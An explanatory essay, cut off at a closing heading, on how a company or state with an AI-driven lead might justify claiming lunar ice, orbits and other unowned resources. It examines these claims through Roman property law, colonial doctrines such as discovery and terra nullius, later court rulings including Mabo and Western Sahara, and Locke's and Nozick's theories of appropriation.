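# How first movers with advanced AI might justify claiming unowned resources

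## What "unowned" means and what advanced AI could put within reach

Original appropriation is the acquisition of property in something that had no owner. Most owners instead get their property from a previous owner, as when someone buys a house. But every such chain of transfers began with someone who took a thing that belonged to nobody, and philosophers and lawyers have disagreed for centuries about what could make that first taking rightful. European colonial powers relied on some of their answers when they claimed land they called empty. The old arguments matter again because advanced AI may give one company or state (a "first mover") the means to reach unowned resources, on the Moon and elsewhere, years before anyone else can.

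The south pole of the Moon is the nearest example. Crater floors there that never get sunlight hold water ice, which a base could turn into drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel, and some of the high ground nearby gets enough sunlight to power machines. Such ground is scarce. NASA studied the whole region for its crewed landings and narrowed it to nine candidate areas, each about 15 kilometres across, according to Space Daily's *NASA studied the entire lunar South Pole and narrowed humanity's landing options* (2026). *New space race*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the pole as a focal point of competition between the United States and China.

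Firefly Aerospace, a US company, has passed the critical design review for a lander that it plans to launch to the Moon's south pole in 2029 (Dinner, 2026, *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*). It will land near Haworth crater with two rovers that will look for signs of water (GeekRadar, 2026, *Blue Ghost’s south pole mission needs sunlight to study lunar darkness*). NASA also plans to send three small rovers to the Moon with a single instruction to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground (Kanjumba, 2026, *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*).

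Now suppose that one company gets much better at this than everyone else. Its AI systems design the landers and run the rovers, and some time in the 2030s its machines land on a sunlit ridge beside an icy crater. They put up solar panels, clear a landing pad and start digging. No rival can land there for another six years. The company plainly owns its robots. It might also claim the ice in its tanks, the ice still in the crater, the ridge, or a right to keep the next arrival at a distance, but accepting one of these claims does not settle the others.

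### Ownerless things and common places

International lawyers still use two terms from the Roman jurists. A *res nullius* belongs to nobody, and anyone may acquire it by taking it. A *res communis* is open to use by all, and nobody may acquire it as a whole. In Roman law, wild animals, birds, fish and gems lying on a beach were *res nullius*, and whoever caught or found one owned it. The air, running water, the sea and the seashore were *res communis*.

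In *Past as Prologue*, an article on what Roman law can contribute to the law of the Moon, Oliver (2023) argues that the two categories worked together. The sea was common so that anyone could fish in it, and a fish, once caught, belonged to the fisherman alone. Oliver borrows A. Capurso's image of a container that nobody may own but whose contents anyone may own. The jurists required actual control, and most of them held that a hunter who had wounded an animal did not own it until he caught it. By that reasoning, the company owns the ice in its tanks but has no claim yet to the ice in the crater.

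International lawyers apply the same two terms to territory, where they are opposites. *Res nullius* is land that no state holds but any state could acquire, while *res communis* is an area that no state can acquire. Max Huber, the judge in the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration, distinguished the high seas, which cannot form the territory of a state, from lands without a master, which do not yet do so. Lawyers generally considered the Moon *res nullius* until the 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred its national appropriation.

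Claims to territory raise questions of sovereignty as well as property. A state has sovereignty over an area when it makes and enforces the law there to the exclusion of other states. Property is a claim that someone holds under a body of law, and lawyers commonly break it into rights to possess a thing, use it, keep others away from it and transfer it. A French farmer, for example, can own a field that is under France's sovereignty. No state has sovereignty over the Moon, so it is less obvious who would uphold the company's claim there if a rival contested it. Oliver answers that states keep jurisdiction over their own people and machines wherever they go, and can on that basis recognise ownership of what the machines collect. Jurisdiction over ships on the high seas works in much the same way. Ownership of the ground itself is harder to recognise on this basis, because anyone who held all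 four rights over territory would have something very close to sovereignty over it.

Using a place falls between owning it and owning what comes out of it, and most of the trouble will probably start with use. A Roman could build on the seashore, but he got no lasting title to the sand underneath, and the authorities could stop him if the building got in the public's way. That works while there is plenty of shore. Oliver concedes that the Roman scheme treated resources as practically unlimited, but space in a 15-kilometre landing area is limited. A fishing boat moves on and leaves room for the next one, but solar panels stay on the ridge, and the exhaust of a landing rocket blasts soil at whatever stands nearby. A company that claims only the ice in its tanks could still end up as the only one able to work there.

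### The resources at issue

Lunar ice is a small part of what a first mover might reach. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that many materials that are fairly scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids and on other planets and moons. Sunlight has no owner and nobody can carry it off, so a first mover would take the place where it falls, such as a stretch of ocean or a position in space. The supply in space is roughly a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, establishing a presence that others would find hard to challenge, whatever the legal doubts.

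Orbits are positions too, and satellites that crowd into the same ones risk collision. Demand for orbits may grow, as engineers now take seriously the idea of putting data centres there, where solar power is more intense and nearly constant. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, this depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket bringing launch costs down to around $100 a kilogram or less. SpaceX already has a long lead in reaching orbit, carrying out five of every six US launches, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Satellites also need radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry signals. Transmitting does not use a frequency up, but two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so an early user with a recognised claim can keep later ones off.

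Most of what exists is much further away. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars, and that the first missions would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building on arrival. The journeys would take a very long time, but the decision to launch could come soon after the first industry in space, and perhaps the question of who gets what would come with it.

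Data, inventions and software differ from all of these because copying them takes nothing away from anyone. If two companies survey the same seabed, each has all the measurements. A first mover can keep such things to itself only through secrecy or a state-granted right to exclude others, such as a patent. Inventions that nobody has made yet are therefore a resource of a kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale. US copyright requires a human author, so software that an AI system wrote with no human contribution may also belong to nobody. Anyone with a copy could then use it, or build on it and claim what they added.

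### From automated research to an industrial lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that AI could put one party far ahead starts with research. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In March 2025 they estimated that the number of AI systems of near-frontier ability that companies could run was rising about 25-fold a year. They attributed this to the hardware available for running them, which was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and to the work each unit of hardware could do, which was growing about tenfold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a little of the world's research, but once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

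AIs that do research might also improve AI itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this process would sustain itself if doubling the research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. Each doubling of the digital workforce would then make the next one possible, until some other limit stopped it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this loop a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress, but their main argument does not depend on it.

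MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, close to doubling every year. Their model allows for new ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, with no feedback loop and no further growth in the size of training runs, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

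One objection is that research requires physical work as well as thinking. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments far better and replace some of them with simulations. They also multiply their estimate of the effort required by ten to allow for physical constraints, and still find a wide margin. But the factor of ten is a guess. If physical testing is the main constraint in rocketry or mining, even a vast amount of extra thinking will not help much with the ridge on the Moon.

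To put machines up there, a leader needs factories as well as knowledge, and so far the supply of workers has limited how fast factories can multiply. Robots controlled by capable AI would remove that limit, because they could mine, assemble parts, and build more factories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. Binder (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, without assuming any new technology. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The incentive to build such an economy would be strong, because a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

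This stage would begin later than the surge in AI and move more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies immediately, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Rivals would therefore have some time to see the factories being built.

Even so, a short lead could be a large advantage. If output doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival, and the ratio holds while both grow at that rate. If growth is accelerating, the ratio widens even if the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, two years later. When countries compete for one particular place, the ratio hardly matters, because arriving six months early may be enough.

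Binder's scenario depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder thinks no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and some forecasters now expect it sooner. By August 2026, Binder writes, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots were less advanced; they were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

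### "Seizers keepers" and the positions on either side

If a first mover does get far ahead, the result could be what the philosopher William MacAskill calls "seizers keepers", where whichever country, or possibly company, grabs a space resource first holds on to it indefinitely. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he predicts that this is "reasonably likely" to happen in practice, and he thinks it could squander almost all of the potential value. Seizers keepers differs from first possession, the legal rule that the first to take control of an unowned thing owns it. Courts can apply that rule and set limits to it, as the Roman jurists did with the wounded animal. Seizers keepers doesn't depend on courts, because the holder keeps the resource as long as nobody can dislodge it.

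A first mover's advantage might also last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The first allocation would then be permanent, so whoever had the most power when settlement began could keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a leader who took the resources of the solar system could come to dominate everyone else without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. This is hard to judge by ordinary standards, because theft means taking something from its owner and these resources have none.

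One argument that such a claim is rightful, and not merely successful, is that the company owns the ice because it found it, dug it out and made it useful. Another is that early claims benefit everyone by attracting investment, or are needed to stop a worse rival from getting there first. Opponents of both arguments hold that unowned resources belong to humanity in common, so nobody may take them permanently without everyone else's agreement or a share for them. *Star Wars* (2025), from the British think tank Common Wealth, takes this view of space and describes it as one of humanity's few remaining commons.

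Some of the disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects plenty to be left for latecomers will accept an early claim more readily than someone thinking of nine landing areas. Both can look at how first-come rules have worked for orbits and radio frequencies. The rest of the disagreement is about whether existing treaties already forbid the claims, whether anyone could hold a much stronger party to a limit, and what a fair division would be if they could.

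## How colonisers justified taking land they called empty

Between the 1490s and the early twentieth century, European states claimed the Americas, Australia and most of Africa, though people already lived on nearly all of that land. They needed to explain why the inhabitants' rights did not prevent this and why other European powers should keep out. International lawyers now group many of these arguments under the term *terra nullius*, meaning land that is under no sovereign and so open to any state that occupies it. But the arguments were distinct, and several did not require the land to be empty. A first mover could most easily reuse the arguments for keeping rivals out, because they work just as well where nobody lives.

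### Discovery

In 1493 Pope Alexander VI issued decrees granting the Spanish monarchs the lands found, and still to be found, to the west. This assumed that a pope had worldly authority over people who had never heard of him. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian, rejected the assumption in a lecture of 1538–39, the *Relectio prior de Indis recenter inventis* (translated into English as *The First Relectio*). He argued that the Pope had worldly power only where spiritual purposes required it, and had none over unbelievers. He also argued that even a pope who ruled the world could not have given part of it to a king.

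Vitoria then turned to discovery, which he said was the only title Columbus originally sailed with. He accepted that Spain could have acquired an uninhabited region by finding and occupying it, under the Roman rule for ownerless things. But the Indians were true owners before any Spaniard arrived, so finding them gave Spain no more right to their land "than if it had been they who had discovered us".

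Vitoria thought that Spaniards had a right to travel in the Americas, to trade, and to share in whatever the inhabitants left open to other foreigners, including gold and pearls that nobody had yet taken. If the inhabitants blocked this by force and persuasion failed, he thought Spain could fight them and, as a last resort, depose their rulers. He considered people innocent if they attacked armed strangers out of fear, and allowed the Spaniards only to defend themselves against them. Even so, a right of access that sounded modest ended up supporting conquest. A first mover that asks only for freedom to explore and use resources could also end up justifying conquest if it treats every obstruction as a wrong that warrants force.

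Discovery survived Vitoria's criticism, mainly as a rule among the claimants. Its leading statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1823 decision in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*. The plaintiffs traced their claim to land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold in 1773 and 1775, while M'Intosh held a grant from the United States. According to NYU Law, the two properties apparently did not overlap. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the European powers all wanted the same continent and needed a rule to stop them fighting over it. Under the rule they settled on, discovery gave title against other European governments, and possession then completed that title. The Indians kept a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the discovering government or its successor. The sales of 1773 and 1775 had therefore passed no title that a U.S. court would enforce.

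The rule made the discoverer the only lawful buyer of the Indians' land. The Indians had no part in making it, and it lowered the value of what they held by removing every other bidder.

Marshall did not claim that this was just. He called the Europeans' claims "pompous" and described turning the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest as an extravagant pretension. But he reasoned that if a government asserts such a principle and sustains it, and most people's property comes to depend on it, the principle "becomes the law of the land, and cannot be questioned". This is probably the most important part of the case for a first mover, because a weak claim to a lunar ridge could become very hard to undo once enough people had bought, lent and built in reliance on it.

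### Unfarmed land and unrecognised law

Discovery gave a settler no particular reason to think he could clear the forest next to his house. John Winthrop, soon to be governor of the Massachusetts Bay colony, offered one in 1629. He argued that the Indians of New England had only a natural right to use their land and did not own it, because they enclosed none of it and kept no cattle to improve it. In his view, settlers could take the land as long as they left the Indians their cornfields and enough land to live on. But the cornfields show that people he described as having no settled property were farming. Settlers often paid the Indians as well. Marshall records that Massachusetts encouraged those who moved into what are now Maine and New Hampshire to secure their land by buying the Indians' acquiescence.

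Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He reasoned that the earth could no longer feed everyone by hunting and herding, so every nation had a duty to cultivate its land. Peoples who roamed over more land than they needed could not complain if crowded nations settled part of it. Vattel did not extend this to Mexico and Peru, whose conquest he called a usurpation, and he praised the New England colonists and William Penn for buying land anyway. He also held that no nation could claim more than it could settle and use. This rule seriously limited a kingdom with a few thousand colonists overseas, but it would do little to limit a company whose robots could build more robots.

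Colonisers sometimes claimed cultivated land too, which their argument about uncultivated land did not cover. Queensland annexed the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait north of Australia, in 1879. The Meriam people who lived there were keen gardeners whose plots had known owners and passed from father to son, and a visiting officer reported in 1882 that they "absolutely refuse to sell their land at any price". Justice Gerard Brennan reviewed this history in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992) and doubted that an argument about uncultivated land could ever have covered the islands. Yet the law treated the Crown as their owner for more than a century after the annexation.

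The legal basis for that was a different argument, that the inhabitants had no political order for English law to recognise. William Blackstone, who wrote the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, distinguished two kinds of colony. Settlers in an uninhabited country took English law with them, but a conquered or ceded country kept its own laws until the king changed them. Blackstone had misgivings about taking inhabited land, and wrote that founders of colonies should have asked how "driving out or massacring the innocent and defenceless natives" could agree with nature, reason or Christianity.

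New South Wales had inhabitants, but Britain made no treaty with them and declared no conquest. Judges classed it with uninhabited countries. In *Cooper v. Stuart* (1889) the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for the colonies, described New South Wales as "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain annexed it. The dispute was over ten acres that the colonial government wanted for a park. No Aboriginal person was a party, so nobody had much reason to show the judges evidence of Aboriginal law.

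Brennan's account shows that the reasoning was circular. New South Wales was supposed to count as a settled colony because its people had no recognised sovereign. But judges inferred the lack of a sovereign from the classification, since Britain could otherwise have acquired the colony only by conquest or treaty. In 1971, in *Milirrpum v. Nabalco*, Justice Richard Blackburn heard evidence about Aboriginal society in the Northern Territory and found a subtle and elaborate system that deserved the name "a government of laws, and not of men", if any system did. He still ruled against the Aboriginal plaintiffs, because he held that a colony's class was a question of law that the Privy Council had already answered.

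### Civilisation and trusteeship

Some claimants said they were giving the inhabitants something in return. Marshall wrote, with some irony, that Europe's rulers had no difficulty convincing themselves that civilisation and Christianity were ample compensation for lost independence. Vitoria, who took the religious argument seriously, thought Spain could use force against rulers who prevented preaching or punished converts, but he did not accept refusal to convert as a ground for war. He also feared the Spaniards had gone further than human or divine law allowed.

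By the twentieth century the argument had shifted to stages of development. *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919) concerned land that the colonial authorities had not yet granted to anyone. Counsel for the African inhabitants argued that it had always been theirs. The Privy Council replied that some peoples were so low "in the scale of social organization" that nobody could translate their ideas of rights into property as English lawyers knew it. It added that preserving African rights would have been "fatally inconsistent with white settlement of the country". This second reason does not depend on how the Africans organised their lives, and it would defeat any right that conflicted with white settlement, however well documented.

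Trusteeship is a more respectable form of the argument because it puts duties on the holder. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant, also from 1919, placed former German and Ottoman territories under the care of "advanced nations" as a "sacred trust of civilisation". The governing powers had to report to the League every year, and the Covenant promised eventual independence to some of the Ottoman territories. But the people living under the trust could not dismiss the trustee. A company that offered to look after the lunar south pole for humanity would be asked who could replace it if it did the job badly.

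### Rivals and effective occupation

Marshall's discovery rule was meant to keep rivals from fighting, but fear of rivals also led states to make claims. In December 1897 Mexico sent a gunboat to Clipperton, a remote atoll in the eastern Pacific, after hearing a false report that Britain wanted it. The landing party found three men collecting guano for a San Francisco company, made them take down an American flag, raised a Mexican one and sailed away two days later. France objected that it had claimed the atoll in 1858, and in 1909 the two governments asked the King of Italy to arbitrate. Victor Emmanuel III (1931), in *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique*, recorded the rumour about Britain but gave it no weight in deciding who was sovereign.

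Pre-emption often explained why a government acted when it did, but the government needed another argument to justify its title to the land. In the Mabo litigation, for example, the trial judge found that control of the Torres Strait and of the sea route to India was among the main purposes of annexing the Murray Islands. That gives Britain a motive, but it does not justify taking the Meriam people's gardens.

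States that feared rivals would shut them out with flags and maps had an interest in asking for more than a declaration of ownership. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the colonial powers agreed that a state taking new territory on the African coast had to notify the other signatories, who included no African rulers, and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. Victor Emmanuel III pointed out that these obligations covered only the coasts of Africa and bound only the signatories.

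The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas Case (U.S. v. Netherlands)* (1928) is the fullest statement of the doctrine, known as effective occupation. The dispute was over Palmas, an island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. A Spanish expedition apparently saw the island in October 1526, and the United States claimed it as part of the Philippines, which Spain had ceded in 1898. The Netherlands relied on agreements that the Dutch East India Company had made with local princes from 1677 onwards. Huber, the sole arbitrator, found no evidence that the Spanish had even landed on the island when they discovered it.

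Spain could not cede more than it had, so Huber asked what rights it held in 1898. Even if seeing an island was enough to give full sovereignty in 1526, he reasoned, a right must also meet the conditions that later law sets for keeping it, and by the nineteenth century international law required effective occupation. If discovery gave only an "inchoate" title, which the holder still has to complete, Spain had to complete it within a reasonable time and did not. In either case, another state's continuous and peaceful display of authority would prevail. Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

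In some ways this is a good rule for limiting a first mover, because it defeats claims based only on a survey or a flag and allows later law to tighten the conditions on an earlier right. Huber also insisted that sovereignty brings duties, such as protecting the rights of other states and their nationals. But by "peaceful" he meant at peace with other states, so the test did not require the inhabitants' consent. The rule also restrained empires largely because keeping officials and soldiers in distant places was expensive. An AI leader with enough robots could occupy many places continuously, and might pass the test more easily than any empire did.

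### Companies with the powers of governments

Private companies made many of these claims. In 1609 King James I gave the company behind the Virginia colony 400 miles of coast and all the land behind it "from sea to sea", although nobody in England knew how far away the other sea was. In 1620 the Plymouth Company received all the land between the fortieth and forty-eighth parallels. It sold what is now Massachusetts to a group of buyers in 1627, and a year later a royal charter gave them powers of government. The Dutch gave some merchants a trading grant in the same region in 1614, and by 1621 they had granted the whole territory to their West India Company.

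The arrangement suited both sides because the company put up money and people, and the state lent it the authority to exclude others. The Dutch East India Company went furthest, making treaties with local rulers and keeping its own soldiers. In the *Island of Palmas case* (1928), Huber treated its acts as those of the Dutch state. The official summary of the case lists the company as a subject of international law, meaning it had rights and duties directly under that law. Companies still played this role much later. The Privy Council described the settlement of Southern Rhodesia as "pioneered by the Company and controlled by the Crown", referring to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company.

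A company without state backing was in a much weaker position. When France asked Washington about the guano collectors on Clipperton, the US government answered that it had given their employer no concession and claimed no sovereignty there, so their American flag carried no legal weight.

Colonial companies and proprietors could keep their land after losing the power to govern it. When the Carolinas' proprietors lost control of the colony, Lord Carteret gave up his share of the government but kept his title to the soil, which stood until the American Revolution. By contrast, when an English court annulled the Virginia Company's charter, the land went back to the Crown along with the powers of government. Charles II also badly wanted Maine, but the grantees sold it to Massachusetts and he did not dare to contest the sale. A government that lets a company claim resources now, expecting to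 regulate it later, may find that it can regulate the company but cannot get the resources back.

Lawyers disagree about how far this history applies to space. A US statute of 2015 entitles American citizens to own the space resources they obtain. Durrani (2019), in *Interpreting “Space Resources Obtained”*, argues that private mining comes close to a claim of sovereignty because it is hard to separate from mining by the state. Another argument, drawn from property theory and colonial history, is that a state claims sovereignty when it confers property rights over space resources. Durrani also warns against letting the first miners' practice become customary law, since the richest states would then write it. Oliver's comparison with fishing boats supports the opposite view, because states recognise ownership of a catch without claiming the sea. That comparison applies better to ice that has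 already been mined than to a grant of land, such as 400 miles of coast.

### What later courts rejected

In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, when Spain colonised it from 1884. The judges answered unanimously in *Western Sahara* (1975) that it had not. They found that the people there were nomadic but lived in organised tribes, under chiefs who could represent them. Spain itself had relied on agreements with those chiefs, some of them signed by a private body, the Sociedad Española de Africanistas. According to the judges, states in that period generally acquired such territory through agreements with local rulers, and so derived their title from those rulers rather than holding an original title to ownerless land.

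The judges did not decide whether the agreements were valid or whether Spain's title was lawful, because the General Assembly had not asked them to. Their test for *terra nullius* still depended on whether the land's inhabitants had "a social and political organization", so someone had to judge whether a people was organised enough. Judge Fouad Ammoun, who wrote separately, praised an argument made on behalf of Zaire that the tie between people and the land of their ancestors is itself the basis of ownership. On his reading, no inhabited land could be *terra nullius*. His test is harder to abuse because an outsider only has to see that somebody lives there.

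In the Australian case *Mabo*, Brennan quoted the Western Sahara opinion at length, and six of the seven judges held that the common law recognises native title to land where governments have not extinguished it. Brennan's central step was to separate sovereignty from ownership. He reasoned that when Britain acquired the power to govern Australia, the Crown did not become the owner of land that other people already occupied. Judges had thought it did only because they assumed the land had no other owner, and Brennan called the theory behind that assumption "false in fact and unacceptable in our society".

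Nettheim (1992), in *Mabo case*, stressed that the decision did not put sovereignty in issue, because Australian courts cannot review the act by which the Crown acquired the territory. Titles that the Crown had already granted also stayed valid. By four to three, the judges declined to hold that extinguishing native title by a conflicting grant was generally a wrong requiring compensation, though the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975 limited what governments could do after that date. Parliament then passed the Native Title Act of 1993, which, according to Founding Docs, enabled Indigenous people to claim traditional rights to unalienated land. The court's decision came 204 years after the first British settlement, when other people already held much of the best land under titles that courts would not overturn.

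### Whether "terra nullius" was the doctrine at the time

The judges in *Mabo* wrote as if *terra nullius* had been the basis of British claims from the start, and the Australian Dictionary of Biography places it "at the heart of Australian law since 1788". Henry Reynolds did much to establish this account in *The Law of the Land* (1987). He argued that the colonists had treated Aboriginal people as having no property, even though British law, properly applied, should have protected their property.

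Michael Connor replied in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005) that the founders of the colony never used the phrase and that modern historians had read it back into the record. Andrew Fitzmaurice, who traced its history, also found that jurists began to use it only around the end of the nineteenth century. But he showed that it grew out of older arguments about the Roman rule of first taking, which both critics and defenders of empire had used. The British usually bought land from its inhabitants in North America but not in Australia. Stuart Banner, who studied what officials did, explained the difference partly by James Cook's and Joseph Banks's reports of Australia as a thinly peopled country without farms.

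Connor seems to be right that colonisers used words other than *terra nullius*. Blackstone wrote of "desert uninhabited" countries, a parliamentary committee in 1837 called Aboriginal society "barbarous", and Lord Watson in *Cooper v. Stuart* said "practically unoccupied". Even in 1931 Victor Emmanuel III wrote *territorium nullius*. But Banner's evidence is about conduct, so it holds whatever the policy was called. The same 1837 committee reported that the British had "utterly disregarded" Aboriginal claims to the soil. A claimant can act on a doctrine of empty land without announcing it, so it makes sense to look at whose consent a new rule requires as well as how it describes the place.

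### An island with nobody on it

Clipperton Island really was empty when France claimed it. On 17 November 1858 a French naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, wrote out a declaration of sovereignty on board a merchant ship as it sailed past about half a mile offshore. A few sailors got ashore with difficulty, but the ship departed three days later without leaving any sign of the claim on the island. A Honolulu newspaper printed the declaration in December, and France did nothing more on Clipperton for 39 years.

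Victor Emmanuel III awarded Clipperton to France. He agreed with Mexico that an occupier must really take possession, which normally means setting up an organisation able to enforce its rights. But he reasoned that the purpose of the organisation is to put the territory at the state's disposal. A completely uninhabited place may be at the state's undisputed disposal from the moment the state appears there, and possession is then complete. He found that France did not lose the island by ignoring it afterwards, because it had never meant to give it up.

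The Clipperton award binds only France and Mexico, and it is hard to reconcile with Huber's insistence that a sovereign must keep displaying its authority. The German journal that printed it in 1933 offered no detailed critique and only referred readers to Huber's award. The two decisions are partly compatible, though, because Huber accepted that uninhabited places need less frequent displays of authority. Under both, land is easier to claim if it is really empty. If only the Clipperton rule applied to the Moon, a single landing might be enough to secure a whole crater permanently, and the people with most reason to object would be those who could not yet get there.

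For each argument, the table lists the premise it depended on, the people it left out, and how a company or state with a lead in AI might make it today.

| Argument | Hidden premise | Who was left out | Form it could take for an AI first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A rule that the claimants accept among themselves also binds everyone else | The inhabitants, and peoples without ocean-going ships | "Our probes mapped this ice first, so anyone else who wants it must deal with us." |
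| Vacant or uncultivated land | Only the claimant's kind of use counts as use | Hunters, herders, and farmers whose fields the settlers discounted | "Nobody is using this ridge, and our machines could start tomorrow." |
| No recognised political order | The claimant may judge whether other people's law is really law | Aboriginal peoples and Torres Strait Islanders | "No working authority governs this place, so our own rules apply." |
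| Civilising mission and trusteeship | The trustee may appoint itself and decide when the trust ends | The people living under the trust | "We will manage these resources for humanity and share them when the time is right." |
| Pre-emption of a rival | The rival is certain to come, and only a claim can stop it | The inhabitants, and states with no part in the rivalry | "If we don't take the pole, a less responsible power will." |
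| Effective occupation | Being able to hold a place is a reason to be given it | The inhabitants, and anyone who could not afford a garrison | "Our robots have run this site without a break for six years." |
| Grant to a company | A government can give away what it does not yet hold | The inhabitants, and later governments that wanted the land back | "Our licence entitles us to whatever we can extract." |

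## The argument that labour and use create title

A company digging ice from a crater that nobody owns might claim that it needs no treaty or government grant because its own work made the ice its property. The classic version of this argument is in chapter 5 of John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689), and advocates of private property in space still rely on it. Automation poses an unusually serious problem for the argument, because Locke assumed that one man could do only a limited amount of work.

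### Locke's argument and his use of America

Locke assumed that God gave the earth to mankind in common. He had to explain how anyone could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent. He began with the idea that each man owns himself, and therefore his labour. When a man takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it, and so others lose their right to it.

Locke's example is a man who has eaten acorns that he picked up under an oak. They were clearly his by the time he digested them, so Locke asks when they became his. He reasons that if gathering the acorns did not make them his, neither did carrying them home or boiling them. Nor did the man need the consent of all mankind, since he would have starved waiting for it. Locke applied the same rule to fish caught in the ocean and even to a hare that someone is still chasing, which is more generous than the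 Roman rule for wounded animals. A man could also acquire as much land as he cultivated and could use the product of.

Locke held that a man may take only what he can use before it spoils, and that if the grass rots inside his fence, anyone else may take the land. He also wrote that labour gives title "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others", a clause philosophers call the Lockean proviso. He compared taking land in this way to drinking from a river, which harms nobody because a whole river is left. Scholars disagree about whether he meant the proviso as a strict condition or was only observing that early takers had met it. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, set out to map the range of reasonable readings because he doubted that scholars would ever settle on one.

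Money loosened the limit on waste. Without it, a farmer had no reason to grow much more than his family could eat or barter. Once he could sell the surplus for gold, which does not rot, he could farm far more land without wasting anything. Locke argued that people tacitly agreed to unequal landholdings when they agreed to value gold.

Locke also thought that people without land gained from enclosure, because he believed labour accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of useful products. He reasoned that a man who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as he could from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind.

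Locke drew much of his evidence from America. He estimated that an acre of English wheat was worth £5 a year to mankind, while an equally fertile acre in America yielded less than a thousandth of that. He wrote that a king there lived worse than an English day labourer. He also used America to illustrate how property began, and thought a settler could still plant vacant inland ground there without harming anyone. He accepted that an Indian owned the deer he killed, but thought that great tracts of land still lay in common because their inhabitants did not use money and had more land than they could use. As the settlers did in their own arguments, he counted only one way of using land. Locke had been secretary to the proprietors of Carolina and to the Council for Trade and Plantations, according to the University of Maryland's *A Political Treatise for the Ages*.

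Locke held that nobody could enclose an English common without the other commoners' consent, because the law had left it common by agreement. Someone who sees the Outer Space Treaty as that kind of agreement could accept the rest of Locke's chapter on property and still deny that a company can own a crater by working it.

### Nozick's tomato juice and his weaker proviso

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defended strong property rights but doubted that mixing labour could explain them. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly through the water, comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He also asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own the plot, the whole planet, or more. A fence would presumably give its builder only the fence and the ground directly under it.

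One reply is that "mixing" is a metaphor. An essay in Law & Liberty takes it to mean productive labour that creates the goods people need to live, so pouring juice into the sea does not qualify because it produces nothing. This answers the juice example, but Nozick also asked why a worker should own all of a thing when his work added only part of its value. According to a Liberty Fund essay (2021), the philosopher Bas van der Vossen answers that property is justified by what it will let people enjoy in future, regardless of what they mixed in the past. A farmer, for example, needs secure control of the whole field to harvest it.

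Nozick thought the important issue was how a taking affects other people. On a strict reading of Locke's proviso, a taker must leave others the chance to appropriate something too. This seems to rule out permanent property. If Y takes the last available plot, he leaves nothing for Z, so his taking is wrong. But X, who took the second-to-last plot, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X's taking was wrong too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taking, including the first.

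Nozick avoided this result by adopting a weaker proviso. It lets someone claim a thing even if nothing is left for others to claim, as long as losing the free use of it does not leave them worse off than if it had stayed unowned. If it would, the person can still claim it by compensating them. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore cannot charge whatever he likes, but a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals can, because without him nobody would have the drug.

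Another of Nozick's cases more closely resembles the situation at the lunar south pole. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have, and Nozick suggested that this could justify limiting the finder's right, for example by restricting what he can bequeath. He defended time limits on patents similarly. By this reasoning, a company with a six-year lead has a strong claim to the ice at first, but a weaker one from about the time its rivals could have arrived.

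### The case for private title in space

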